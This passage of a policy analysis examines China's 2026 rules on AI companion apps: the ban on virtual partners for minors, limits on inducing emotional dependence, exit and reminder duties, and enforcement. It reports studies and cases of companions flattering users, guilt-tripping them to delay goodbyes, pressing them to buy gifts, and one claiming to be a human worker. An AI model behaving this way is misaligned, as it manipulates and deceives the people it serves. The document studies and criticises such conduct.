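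Both methods reduce privacy, and much of that loss falls on adults, because a provider must check everyone to find the minors. An ID check attaches a legal name to conversations that people may be having because they feel anonymous. Inferring age requires no document, but the provider must analyse what users confide. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, points out in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that model developers, platform operators and the creators of characters may all handle this private data. She considers it unsettled how far platforms should intervene in users' lives. Article 14 requires both identification and privacy but gives no rule for cases where they conflict.

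Children can also turn to lesser-known apps. The Sichuan 16-year-old in China Youth Daily preferred an obscure app that answered nearly everything and rarely used mainstream products, because they refused too many of his questions. The paper searched an app store for AI companionship and found more than 100 apps, with age labels ranging from 4 to 18. Sun told the paper that identifying minors accurately still needed supporting measures from several parties.

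Even if providers could identify minors perfectly, adults would still control the settings in minor mode, and they may not use them or know about the characters they would need to block. Sun's team found that 67.9% of families had no rules on AI. In a much larger survey by the China National Academy of Educational Sciences, which People's Daily also reports, only 17.8% of parents thought that pupils commonly used AI, while 85.6% of pupils had used it for homework.

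### The precedent of gaming limits

China has used age limits of this kind before. Since 2021, minors have been allowed to play online games for only three hours a week, a restriction that follows the same logic as the new ban, according to Razomua's *China Bans Teenagers from Communicating with Romantic Chatbots*. Enforcement is also similar. Games use real-name registration to put minors into a youth mode, but a child with an adult's ID can get past it.

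The evidence on whether the gaming limits worked is mixed. In 2022 the China Game Industry Group Committee, an industry body, declared gaming addiction among minors basically solved and reported that more than 75% of them played for less than three hours a week. The industry had an interest in that conclusion, and play on a parent's account is hard to count. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle et al., 2023) examined an earlier, looser limit from 2019. The study analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common. But its data did not separate minors from adults, so it could have missed a fall in heavy gaming among minors, and it did not cover the stricter 2021 limit.

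Companions are probably harder to restrict than games. A game is easy to recognise and hours of play are easy to count, but whether a chatbot acts as a virtual sister depends partly on what the user types. A child locked out of a game cannot make another one, but can ask almost any general chatbot to talk like an older sister. Article 14 will not prevent this if the chatbot is exempt from the Measures or its makers think it is.

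### Banning a relationship or banning content

The main argument for banning a kind of relationship builds on Chen Zihan's point that lawful messages can add up to harm. China Youth Daily reports that at about two in the morning an AI told the Sichuan teenager that he need not talk to his classmates, that it would always be there, and that only it understood him. A filter for sex or violence would not flag any of these phrases, but they are bad for a lonely 16-year-old to hear every night. If the relationship itself is banned, nobody has to decide which message went too far, and the provider does not have to measure a child's dependence.

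Content rules had also worked badly in role-play apps. According to Sixth Tone, MiniMax withdrew Glow, a companion app, from several app stores in April 2023 over pornographic material. Its product manager had said that 80% of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with their companions. The figure is one manager's remark and isn't specific to minors, but it suggests that romantic characters lead to sexual content so often that filtering protects children poorly.

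Sun also argues that children form a sense of themselves from other people's reactions, and that an AI that always approves gives them a false one. Younger children may also mistake the character for a real friend. Xu Gaoyang, a therapist at Beijing Anding Hospital, told People's Daily that more of the adolescents coming to the hospital in recent years depend too heavily on AI chat. One 15-year-old girl spoke repeatedly of a vitally important friend before her doctor learned that the friend was an AI. The ban might not cover a case like hers, because she described a friend rather than a partner or relative. Clinicians see the children who are doing worst, so their accounts cannot show how most children who use AI chat fare.

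That gap is the best objection to the ban. The ban sorts characters by role, but Sun is concerned with how they behave. A flattering "classmate" who discourages a child from seeing anybody else may do more harm than a virtual aunt who tells the child to go to bed. The general prohibition on inducing emotional dependence would cover the classmate if officials could prove that it had done so. The American group Common Sense Media avoids the problem by recommending that nobody under 18 use AI companions at all, according to NPR's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025). The same article reports that 80% of the American teenagers surveyed said they put human friendships first, which suggests that most young people who try companions do not come to prefer them.

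An age limit also ignores a person's mental state, which Dong and Wang see as a gap in the Measures as a whole. Article 14 denies a virtual partner to an emotionally stable 17-year-old but lets a desperate 18-year-old keep one. Xin, in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), attributes the ban to a difference in outlook between Chinese and American regulation. American law lets users decide what relationship they want with an AI and intervenes in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese draft treated users as vulnerable and sought to protect the social relationships around them. That explains why regulators might ban a relationship before it has harmed a particular child, but it does not show that the ban will help the child.

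Some children will lose a chatbot they turned to with private questions. A sixth-grade girl told China Youth Daily that she had set up a virtual boyfriend and asked it about menstruation, sexual assault and school violence, which she would never raise with her parents. She stopped after it described her clothes correctly and claimed to be a paid human worker. Language models sometimes claim to be people, so the claim is weak evidence that a human was replying, but the description of her clothes is harder to explain. Either way, the service was an unsafe place to ask such questions. Bian Yufang, who studies family education at Beijing Normal University, concluded that schools need anonymous question boxes and counsellors whom pupils trust.

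The ban is easiest to defend for products that openly sell romance and for younger children, who are least able to tell a character from a person. The case is weaker for a 17-year-old with few people to talk to, and the survey results cannot strengthen that case because the survey did not compare virtual partners with other uses of AI. Sun supports the Measures as a necessary baseline but expects more from families and schools. For children who already depend heavily on AI, she advises against an outright ban and suggests first reducing the hours they spend using it, then gradually introducing clubs and sport. Article 14 provides no such transition for children whose companion is a virtual partner or relative.

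## The limits on emotional dependence in adults

The Measures do not ban AI romantic partners for adults, but they restrict the methods a company may use to keep users. Chen describes a mainly soft approach to adults that gives them reminders, more control and a guaranteed way out, without forcing anyone to leave. Duan and colleagues likewise think that the regulators are targeting improper manipulation through simulated feeling, and that a warm tone or a human-like persona is acceptable in itself.

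### What providers must and must not do

Four articles contain most of the relevant rules:

- **Article 8, item 5** forbids excessive catering to users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction, with a further phrase about damage to their real relationships.
- **Article 8, item 6** forbids emotional manipulation and similar methods that lead users into unreasonable decisions and harm their lawful rights and interests.
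- **Article 10** forbids a provider to make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. The provider must also be able to warn of excessive dependence and guide users on emotional boundaries.
- **Article 18** requires the provider to make clear that the user is talking to AI, to repeat this prominently when it finds signs of excessive dependence, and to remind the user to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.
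- **Article 19** requires the provider to stop the service promptly when the user asks to leave, and forbids it to obstruct the exit by carrying on the conversation.

The wording of Article 10 changed slightly, from "design goal" in the draft to "service goal" in City-Yuwa's translation of the final text. A design goal suggests a decision made before launch, while a service goal could arguably include whatever the company pursues while running the app, such as a weekly target for minutes per user.

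Item 6 became narrower in one respect. The draft prohibited luring users into unreasonable decisions through "emotional traps" and other tricks. The final version also requires harm to the user's rights and interests. Duan and colleagues expect it to apply to improper sales prompts and investment advice, among other things. The distinction between a charming request and manipulation will matter a good deal on apps where users buy gifts for characters.

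In City-Yuwa's translation, the two-hour reminder stands in a separate sentence and applies to all users, including someone who opens the app once a month and talks for two and a half hours. Latham & Watkins list it among the steps a provider must take when a user shows signs of dependence, which makes it easy to misread as applying only to those users.

### The wording of item 5

Item 5 is the main basis for the common summary that China forbids companies to make people dependent on AI, but its wording is less definite. Economic Information Daily reported the Chinese text as 过度迎合用户、诱导情感依赖或者沉迷，损害用户真实人际关系的, which is word for word "excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, damaging users' real relationships". Chinese often leaves out the "and" or "or" between phrases, so a translator has to choose between them.

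The translations differ on whether excessive catering to users breaks the rule only if it damages their relationships. Latham & Watkins uses "and", which makes that damage a required element. City-Yuwa goes further and translates the item as a causal chain, in which the catering induces dependence and the user's relationships suffer. Just Security uses "or", so either dependence or damaged relationships would be enough. Four invented cases show the difference.

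| Case | If damage is required | If damage is an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A companion flatters a man until he cannot get through a day without it, but he still sees his friends | Outside item 5 | Forbidden |
| A companion takes a woman's side against her sister until she breaks off contact, though she seldom uses the app | Outside item 5 | Forbidden |
| A companion flatters a man until he depends on it and stops seeing his friends | Forbidden | Forbidden |
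| A man grows attached to a companion that contradicts him and urges him to go out | Outside item 5 | Outside item 5 |

The grammar favours the first reading. The final character, 的, marks everything before it as one description of forbidden conduct. The drafters also wrote 或者 ("or") between dependence and addiction, and could have repeated it before the words about damage. Item 6 has the same structure and ends with harm to the user's rights, which reads most naturally there as a result of the manipulation.

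The drafting history somewhat supports the second reading. A separate item in Article 7 of the draft prohibited services that damage social relationships, without mentioning dependence. The published text does not show whether the drafters meant to keep that prohibition when they moved the words, or merged it with the language on dependence because a separate ban was too vague.

If item 5 requires damage to relationships, it protects the loneliest people least, because someone with no friends or family nearby has few relationships to damage. Article 10 partly fills this gap by prohibiting companies from making dependence a goal, whether or not any relationship suffers, but officials then have to show what the company intended. A difficult case would be a company that never planned to make users dependent but noticed that its flattering model did so and left it unchanged.

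Under both readings, the limit also applies only when a provider "induces" dependence, so the Measures don't penalise attachment that a user forms without the provider's help.

### One evening, three hours

Suppose a 34-year-old woman talks to her virtual boyfriend on a companion app from eight to eleven in the evening. She gave her age and an emergency contact when she registered.

| Time | What happens | What applies |
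|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | She opens the app | Art. 18: the provider must make clear that she is talking to AI |
| 20:25 | She describes a quarrel with her sister; the character replies that she is right and that her sister never valued her | Art. 8, item 5: one such reply proves little, but months of them could amount to excessive catering |
| 21:10 | She mentions that she has cancelled dinner with friends, for the third time this month, to stay in and chat | Art. 18: if the provider recognises a tendency to excessive dependence, it must show a prominent reminder that AI generates the replies |
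| 21:40 | The character says it will feel unloved unless she buys it a 500-yuan gift tonight | Art. 8, item 6: a possible breach, if the purchase is unreasonable and harms her interests |
| Just after 22:00 | She has been talking for more than two hours | Art. 18: a reminder to watch the time |
| 22:50 | She types that she is going to bed; the character begs her to stay | Art. 19: a breach, if her message counts as a request to leave |
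| 23:00 | She presses the exit button | Art. 19: the service must stop promptly |

An expressed intention to kill herself would trigger the provider's duties under Article 13 at any point in the evening.

The Measures do not define "continuous use", so it is unclear whether a ten-minute break resets the time counted towards the reminder. They also let the provider deliver the reminder in the dialogue. An AI boyfriend could mention the time tenderly, and the user might take it as another sign that he cares. A plain pop-up would be better at interrupting the mood.

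The message at 22:50 raises a bigger problem. Article 19 mentions requests made through on-screen controls, voice control and keywords. If "good night" counts as a keyword, the character is not allowed to plead. If the app recognises only the word "exit", Article 19 might not cover the pleading, although it could still count as manipulation under Article 8 if it led to the harm that item 6 describes. People usually say goodbye before they close a conversation, so a rule that ignored goodbyes would miss the moment when pleading is most useful for keeping them there.

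It is also unclear how much the notice at eight o'clock achieves. Duan and colleagues expect dependence to become significantly less likely once users clearly know that they are talking to a machine. Yao Rong, a professor of education at East China Normal University, is less confident. In *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), an article from the overseas edition of People's Daily, Yao says that children who keep using such a service may gradually stop minding whether the other party is a machine and care more about getting a response. Adults can behave in the same way. The pig farm worker knows that her character is a program and still talks to it. The notice is worthwhile because it prevents deception, but people can be attached to a program even when they know what it is.

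The legal scholar Cui Jingzi (2026) concludes from this, in *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案*, that a company should not escape responsibility merely because the user knew the service was AI. Cui would ask instead whether the company exploited the user's trust or emotional weakness, taking into account the purpose and duration of the interaction.

### What the provider has to infer

The provider can meet several of these duties with a clock and a working exit button. The duty at 21:10 is much harder to meet because the provider's software has to pick out a remark about dinner, connect it with similar remarks from earlier in the month, and infer the woman's state of mind.

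The draft explicitly required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence. The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* called this a new layer of psychological monitoring. The final text drops that duty, but providers will still largely need to monitor users. Article 18 applies when a provider "discovers" a tendency to dependence, which on its own would give providers a reason not to look. But Article 10 requires them to be able to warn of excessive dependence, and they can hardly do that without examining how people use the service.

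Zhang suggests that companies could monitor the length of single conversations, the frequency of certain emotional words and the share of negative feedback. Software would flag risky conversations as they happened. Zhang also recognizes that the software could make mistakes, since a user absorbed in a long discussion of philosophy may look much like a dependent one in the data. Having employees check such cases would reduce the errors, but they would have to read intimate conversations. Small developers might not be able to afford the system.

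The People's Daily article reports that EVE, MoMood and other companion apps now require adults to enter their name, national ID number and an emergency contact's phone number. A company that scores users' emotional dependence could then hold a judgement about a customer's mental health alongside their legal name and their emergency contact's number. That judgement also has commercial value, because dependent users are likely to be the ones who keep paying.

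As with age checks, the Measures require providers to protect privacy while they look for risks but do not explain how. Cui would allow companies to collect monitoring data only to protect users, and would require human review so that users could have mistakes corrected. Cui warns that without these safeguards, protection could itself infringe users' rights.

Dong and Wang propose a more intrusive system. Before a user opened a high-risk function, such as a customised romantic partner, the provider would assess their risk through questionnaires, age checks and signs in their behaviour. High-risk users might lose access to the most immersive functions, people at moderate risk might get time limits, and everyone else would get the ordinary service. Users could challenge the results, and companies could not use them for commercial profiling or individual pricing. Dong and Wang base the system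 on the suitability check that financial firms make before selling risky investments.

The comparison has limits. An investor's income and experience are fairly easy to establish, and the questions are not especially intimate. Dong and Wang's test would assess the mental condition of every adult who wanted a virtual boyfriend, including the many who would never have come to harm. They say the test is a way to adjust the service and should not, in principle, exclude anyone, but people who fear a bad result may lie or go to an app without a test.

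Changing the product requires less knowledge of the user. Yao argues that showing pop-ups does not prove a platform has done its duty, and that one must also examine whether its design encourages constant interaction and strengthens dependence. If the provider stops the companion from begging at 22:50, it protects the woman without learning anything about her.

### Over-catering as sycophancy

AI researchers use the term sycophancy for much of what item 5 calls excessive catering. It is the tendency of a language model to agree with users, flatter them and endorse what they have done. It arises partly from training, in which developers show people alternative answers, ask which is better and adjust the model towards the preferred ones. People often prefer answers that say they are right, so the model learns to give such answers.

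Companies that make companion apps have a further reason to leave this tendency in place. Dong and Wang call catering to users a functional choice built into the product, which learns from a user's behaviour and reinforces the responses that keep the user talking. A commentary in Zhejiang Daily, *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026), also links constant approval to addiction. Its main figure comes from a survey of more than 40,000 school pupils by a hospital team in Wenzhou, in which about 13% of adolescents had problems in daily life because of excessive AI use. The survey is weak evidence about adults or about AI companions in particular.

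Experiments offer better evidence about adults. Dong and Wang rely on *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), published in Science. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when a user described deceiving somebody. They then ran experiments in which about 2,400 participants considered conflicts between people or discussed one from their own lives. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use that model again.

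This partly resembles the sequence in item 5, in which catering to users leads to more use and worse relationships. The experiments measured what people intended after a brief exchange, so they do not show that anybody lost a friend, and willingness to come back is much weaker than dependence. They also tested general models, without a romantic persona or months of shared history. A companion might have a stronger effect because the user trusts it more, or a weaker one because the user discounts its praise as part of the role.

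The results also show why a company will struggle to decide what counts as "excessive". If users prefer the flattering version, it will score better on every commercial measure of quality, and a provider that makes its characters more honest may lose customers to one that does not. Users' wishes can also be mixed. Zhao Ning asked an AI boyfriend for some contradiction but no lectures about kindness, and the Measures do not specify how far a provider must override such a request.

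### Tactics for delaying a goodbye

The exit rule in Article 19 concerns behaviour that researchers can count directly. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp recorded how characters on six popular companion apps replied to 1,200 farewells. They sorted the manipulative replies into six types. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon or made the user feel guilty. Others hinted at something interesting the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or wrote as though they were physically holding the user back.

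Such replies followed 37% of farewells on average in five of the apps, including Talkie, MiniMax's counterpart to Xingye. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. This result is relevant to the Chinese rule because it suggests that a company can offer a friendly character without these tactics.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effect on 3,300 American adults in four experiments. When participants said goodbye, they received either a manipulative or a neutral reply. The manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the increase. Some people stayed to learn what the character was hinting at, and others stayed to object. In the last experiment, the tactics also made people more likely to say they would abandon the app.

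The multiple of 14 can amount to just a few extra messages, because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. The experiments also measured only the end of one conversation, so they cannot show whether such tactics make anyone dependent over months. But Article 19 forbids obstructing the exit whether or not users become dependent, and these results show that apps do this and that it works in the short term, at least with American adults.

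Cui's proposals fit this evidence closely. The first two entries on Cui's proposed list of forbidden designs are making users feel guilty to keep them from leaving, and promising exclusive affection to draw them into irrational spending. The first matches one of the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues counted, and the second would give item 6 a concrete example.

### Whether a standard can define dependence

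The rules do not define emotional dependence. This matters because, as Just Security points out, one person's harmless comfort can be another's dependency, and officials will have trouble separating companionship from entertainment, support and addiction. The security assessment does not resolve this, since it covers data on users and the time they spend but has no separate heading for dependence.

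Zhang adds that mental health crises usually have several causes, including a person's existing vulnerability and circumstances, and that an AI may have contributed only a little. A widower who talks to a companion for four hours a night may depend on it because the app trained him to, or because his wife died. The evidence is also disputed on whether companions ease loneliness or deepen it. A provider has to act on such cases without a test to distinguish between them, and officials can later decide that it chose wrongly.

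The usual reply is that technical standards can supply the detail a general rule leaves out, as they often do in Chinese AI regulation. Cui argues for turning the ban on manipulation into standards of behaviour that officials can recognise and check. Zhang expects companies to learn what to avoid from the case of the first company that the authorities punish.

How well this reply works depends on what a standard tries to define. A standard for manipulative design looks feasible. An inspector could run a few hundred scripted goodbyes on an app, much as De Freitas and colleagues did, and count the replies that plead with users or try to make them feel guilty. The same approach works for other kinds of catering. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) put 368 prompts to four language models and classified the replies by whether they encouraged companionship, maintained boundaries or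 did neither. Replies that encouraged companionship were much more common in all four. INTIMA tests models, although Zhang presents it as a tool for measuring a user's dependence. This makes it more useful to a regulator that wants to avoid monitoring people.

A threshold for dependence in the user is much harder to set. Hours of use are easy to count, but a limit based on them would treat the pig farm worker, who has few other people to talk to, the same as someone who cancels dinners to stay online. Asking about cancelled dinners would separate the two, but it would require the surveillance described above. Cui suggests responding in steps, with basic notices for ordinary use, and stronger reminders and encouragement towards real social contact when dependence becomes excessive. Cui also insists that a bond with a companion is not by itself a reason to restrict anyone. Until a standard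 defines "excessive", each provider has to decide for itself where it begins.

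## How the rules are enforced and fit into China's other AI law

Officials supervise companion apps largely through reports that providers write about themselves. The CAC coordinates this work nationally, and its provincial offices receive and review the reports. If a provider refuses to correct a breach, the authorities can close the service. Articles 22 to 30 of the Measures set out the procedure. As an example, suppose a small company in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, has built an app with AI partners and friends for adults.

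### From launch to the annual review

The company first needs internal systems for auditing its algorithms, reviewing ethical questions, managing content, protecting data and handling emergencies. It then carries out a security assessment and files the report with the CAC office for Zhejiang. In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 22 imposes this duty when a service launches, while Latham & Watkins interpret it as requiring companies to file before launch. Filing before launch is safer because app stores must check for the assessment. Article 22 does not mention approval by the provincial office.

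Article 23 lists eight subjects for the assessment:

1. The safeguards that the provider has built
2. Its handling of training data
3. How it identifies users in extreme situations and intervenes
4. The number of users, their ages and the time they spend
5. Protections for minors, older people and similar groups
6. The handling of complaints and reports
7. The correction of major risks that the provider found or officials pointed out
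8. Any other matter that needs particular attention

Emotional dependence is not a separate item, although preventing it is one of the main aims of the Measures. The company could discuss it under safeguards, because Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence. It could also report that its average user spends three hours a day in the app without saying whether users find it hard to stop. The catch-all item would let a provincial office ask about dependence, but some offices may not.

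A report filed at launch can't contain much about users, since there are no ages, hours of use or complaints to describe yet. The first informative assessment will probably be the one the provider must file when the app reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Either number is enough, so an app that a million people registered for and then abandoned would qualify. The thresholds are low for this market; Maoxiang had about 47 times the monthly threshold in December 2025. Article 22 sets no deadline for the report once an app passes a threshold, and it does not specify whether the provider must report again at a higher number.

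Several other events require an assessment:

- A provider adds companion features to an existing product.
- New technology changes the service significantly.
- The service may create a risk to national security or the public interest.
- A CAC office at provincial level or above orders an assessment.

Replacing the language model could count as a significant change, since it can alter every character's manner overnight.

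Article 26 adds a separate filing for the algorithm, under 2022 rules. The company must update the filing when the details change and cancel it when the service closes, and CAC offices check the filings every year. Under Article 25, app stores must check both the assessment and the filing. If they find a breach, they must refuse to list the app, add a warning to it, suspend it or remove it. This helps regulators reach small developers they might otherwise overlook. But Article 25 covers platforms that distribute apps, so app stores may never review a companion that runs on an ordinary website.

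Every year, the provincial office reviews the assessment reports on paper and verifies their contents. If a provider has not carried out the assessment properly, the office must order it to do so by a deadline and may inspect the company's premises. A paper review depends heavily on what the company chose to write. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (2026) that these conversations are especially hard to supervise because they are private and one-to-one. An official can look at an app's public characters but cannot easily see what a character has been telling one user for six months.

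The Measures also provide for a "sandbox", a platform on which companies can test their services. Article 28 encourages providers to use it but does not require them to. Testing there could give officials evidence other than a company's own description, if the companies with the most questionable products take part.

### Summons, suspension and fines

Suppose the Hangzhou app's characters plead with users to stay and press them to buy gifts. If the company recognises this as a major safety risk, Article 24 requires it to restrict the feature or suspend the service, and to keep records. If officials discover a fairly serious risk, or if an incident has already happened, Article 29 allows them to summon the company's legal representative or the main person in charge. The company must then correct the problem. Regulators used a summons, which is not a fine, against Zhumengdao in 2025, before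 the Measures existed.

Penalties under Article 30 start with other laws. If a law or administrative regulation already covers the breach, officials apply its penalties. Only where there is none do they use the scale in the Measures:

- They warn or publicly criticise the provider and order a correction by a deadline. They can also make it suspend new registrations or other related services.
- If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about 1,500 to 15,000 dollars).
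- If the breach endangers people's lives or health and harm results, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about 15,000 to 30,000 dollars).

The highest fines require actual harm, so they will be hard to impose in cases of dependence. Officials would have to show that a user's health suffered and that the provider's breach contributed to it. The case would be much clearer if a character had encouraged a user to self-harm.

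A companion app could also have to pay more than the 200,000 yuan maximum under other laws. Misuse of chat records, for example, falls under the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches. In Legal Daily's *“机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), Zhang Li, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, says that the same law presumes the company to be at fault in a dispute over personal data unless it can prove otherwise. Users with a privacy complaint therefore have an easier case to make than users who say that a companion made them dependent. Singer and Sheehan expected the CAC, more than lawsuits, to drive enforcement of the new rules.

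Even the highest fine under the Measures is trivial for a large company. A companion app would take in that amount in one month from about 2,000 users spending 100 yuan each. UBTech, which makes humanoid robots, sells a companion model for up to 990,000 yuan, almost five times the highest fine.

Suspension is far more serious. A stop on new registrations prevents an app from replacing the users it loses, and the leading apps were already shrinking. An order to close ends the income. The risk is different for a general chatbot, where companions are only one feature. Article 30 refers to "related services" without defining them, and the natural reading is that officials could suspend just the companion feature. If they read the term more broadly and suspended all of Doubao, ByteDance would lose access to about 345 million monthly users over a feature that most of them may never have opened.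 That seems unlikely, but the loss would be so large that a company's lawyers would have to consider it.

### Enforcement around July 2026

Regulators began acting against companion apps before the Measures took effect. Reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily tested several apps in April and May 2026 and found youth modes that users could skip with one tap, unclear AI labels, sexualised characters and intimate scenes for sale. *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), from the same newspaper, describes what followed. In late May, the internet regulator for a district of Hangzhou reported that it had pressed the app EchoMe to withdraw from app stores and correct its faults. EchoMe was still missing from the stores on 21 July. Another app, MoMood, suspended its whole service on 21 May. When the reporters tested it again in July, users under 18 had to enter a guardian's details and could choose only characters for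 practising English or relieving stress.

These cases show that local officials could already remove an app from the market without the new rules. EchoMe, a small provider, lost about eight weeks of new downloads because of its removal, while some of its competitors were still open.

On 20 July, five days after the Measures took effect, the CAC announced a national campaign whose targets would include AI software with unsuitable personas and suggestive or vulgar output. Reporters who had visited the app Miaowu Xiaoshouji (喵呜小手机) several times since 15 July found that it had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. Their article also quotes Tian Feng, who heads an AI research institute, as saying that a campaign in Shanghai had removed 14,000 agents that broke the rules. This figure comes from Tian as a commentator, and Tian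 did not specify which rules.

The actions that Southern Metropolis Daily describes were removals and corrections, not fines, and mostly concerned sexual content and age checks. A reporter can document either problem with a few screenshots. Emotional dependence is harder to document because a service induces it in private over months, so these early cases are little guide to how officials will enforce the ban on inducing it.

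Age checks also remained easy to get around. *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026), published by Beijing News on 24 August, describes Zhou Qi, a pupil in the last year of junior middle school who had used one companion app for two years and nine months. Zhou Qi had four accounts on it, three of them registered to adults. The adult accounts mostly suggested romantic plots and had no time limit, while the account for minors offered stories about friendship. The overseas edition of People's Daily found that several other apps went further than the Measures require by locking minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., but such a lock would not stop a pupil from using accounts registered to adults. One case does not show how common this is, but Zhou Qi's method needs no technical skill.

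### What the older rules add

The Measures are the latest in a series of Chinese rules on AI, and a companion app has to follow all of them. Xue describes the approach as governing in slices, in which regulators pick out one use of AI and write requirements for its particular risks. Latham & Watkins summarise the main duties under the 2022 and 2023 rules.

| Rules | In force | What they add for a companion app |
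|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Filing of the algorithm; openness about how it works |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Content labels; checks on users' real identity |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Duties on training data, moderation and complaints |
| Content labels | September 2025 | Detailed requirements for labelling AI-generated material |
| Ethics review | March 2026 | An ethics committee and reviews; outside experts for some high-risk work |
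| The Measures | July 2026 | Limits on the relationship between the user and the AI |
| Digital humans | Draft of April 2026 | Would add conditions on using dead people's identities and a further ban on virtual partners for minors |

Suppose the Hangzhou app's virtual boyfriend sends a user a late-night voice message asking her to stay. The voice is synthetic media, so the company must label it and must have checked the user's identity. The rules on generative AI cover the model's training data and the moderation of the character's output. The algorithm that produced the message should appear in the company's filing. The message could comply with all of these older rules and still violate the Measures if it manipulates her or obstructs her from leaving.

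Older rules also explain some effects that people attribute to the Measures. Article 12 requires registration, but the duty to verify a user's real identity comes from the 2023 rules on synthetic media. When companion apps began asking for identity numbers in July, they were at least partly complying with that older requirement, which the new rules had made riskier to ignore.

The 2023 rules on generative AI had also called for combating addiction, but only in general terms, and Singer and Sheehan found no details or subsequent enforcement. The Measures add some details, including the reminder after two hours and the rules on leaving a conversation.

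The rules do not all cover the same companies. The rules on generative AI expressly apply to foreign providers that serve people in China. The Measures do not mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins thinks they probably do not extend to services based abroad. An American companion app used by people in China might therefore have to follow the Chinese rules on content but not the limits on emotional dependence. Under Article 31, a companion that also offers health or financial services must meet the requirements of the authorities for those fields.

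Among China's other AI rules, the ethics rules of March 2026 are the closest in subject to the Measures. According to an overview by the law firm Han Kun (2026), companies, universities and other institutions that work on AI must review ethical risks through a committee with members from technical, ethical and legal backgrounds. Outside experts must check three kinds of high-risk work, including "human-machine fusion" systems that strongly affect people's emotions, life or health. A companion robot or a brain implant seems to fit that description better than a chat app, even though the chat app may affect more people's emotions.

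A company need not repeat the expert check if it has already completed a filing under the rules on algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI and that filing included an ethics review. But regulators wrote those three sets of rules before they had any specific limits on emotional dependence, so an earlier review may not have examined it. For companion apps, the internal ethics review required by Article 9 of the Measures is therefore the more dependable safeguard, although the company's own committee conducts it.

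### The missing technical standard

Singer and Sheehan cite generative AI as an example of how a technical standard fills in a general rule. The 2023 rules required companies to uphold "core socialist values" but did not specify how to test a model for this. Several months later, the standards committee TC260 published a document on how to check training data and model outputs for illegal content. A national standard covering training data, the model and safety measures followed in 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* is an English translation of it from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

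The rules on content labels and the accompanying national standard took effect on the same day, 1 September 2025. The authorities planned to do the same for companions but failed to. SESEC's *TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards, names the planned standard as "Basic Security Requirements for Anthropomorphic Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence". TC260 was supposed to develop it in parallel with the Measures, but the drafters had started from the December version of the rules and had to revise the standard substantially to match the final text.

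The working group's leaders told SESEC that they expected approval of the companion standard in April 2027, nine months after the Measures took effect. Companies may then get more time to prepare. The 2025 standard for generative AI came into force about six months after publication, according to its Chinese text. If the gap is similar, the companion standard would apply from around October 2027.

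The planned standard is mandatory, which is unusual in this field. Companies must follow China's mandatory national standards, but they adopt recommended national standards and industry association standards voluntarily. Ma Yufei, a legal researcher at Renmin University of China, explains in *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* (2026) that courts usually treat a recommended standard as guidance on how careful a company should have been, not as a duty in itself. In Legal Daily on 26 November 2026, Ma counted only one mandatory national standard for these services, the one on labelling messages as AI-generated. Companies therefore still had no official specification for recognising emotionally manipulative messages more than four months after the Measures took effect.

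An association standard fills part of the gap. The Cybersecurity Association of China's *向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025), a guide to providing generative AI to minors, took effect in December 2025. Its drafters included companies from the ByteDance and Alibaba groups, MiniMax (the maker of Xingye), the China Youth and Children Research Center, and the Beijing Internet Court. The companies know how their products work, which should make the guide practical, but they also have an interest in requirements that are cheap to meet.

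The planned standard has two levels of requirements, basic and enhanced, and covers data security, content safety and risk management. SESEC reports that the working group mainly debated over-reliance on AI, the difficulty of preventing risks, privacy (including users' control over deleting a companion's memory), the protection of children, and whether the classification was detailed enough. TC260 is also considering separate guidelines on AI users' personal information, including a proposal that data a user has deleted should no longer appear in the system's answers. If a user deleted a painful subject from a companion's memory, the companion would then have to stop referring to it, even if the provider had stored it in a summary of earlier chats.

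Over-reliance will be the hardest of these subjects to turn into requirements. Ma considers several measures of excessive catering to users, including hours spent, exchanges per day, the proportion of emotional words and the share of use at night. All are indirect, and none can establish whether a companion is catering to someone excessively. Ma expects standards to require procedures instead, such as reminders and limits on night-time use, because an inspector can verify that a company has them. A company could then meet the standard without making its characters any less manipulative.

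Ma proposes grading services by how strongly they imitate a human relationship. The grade would depend on how detailed the persona is, how intensely the service caters to users' emotions, what features it has to keep users coming back, and how persistent the interaction is. Services with higher grades would have heavier duties on labels, time limits, minors and exit. This fits Article 3 of the Measures, which calls for supervision by category and level but defines no levels. Inspectors could assess most of these factors from the product itself, but they would still have to decide how much imitation is too much. Ma regards this as a question of values that technical standards tend to avoid.

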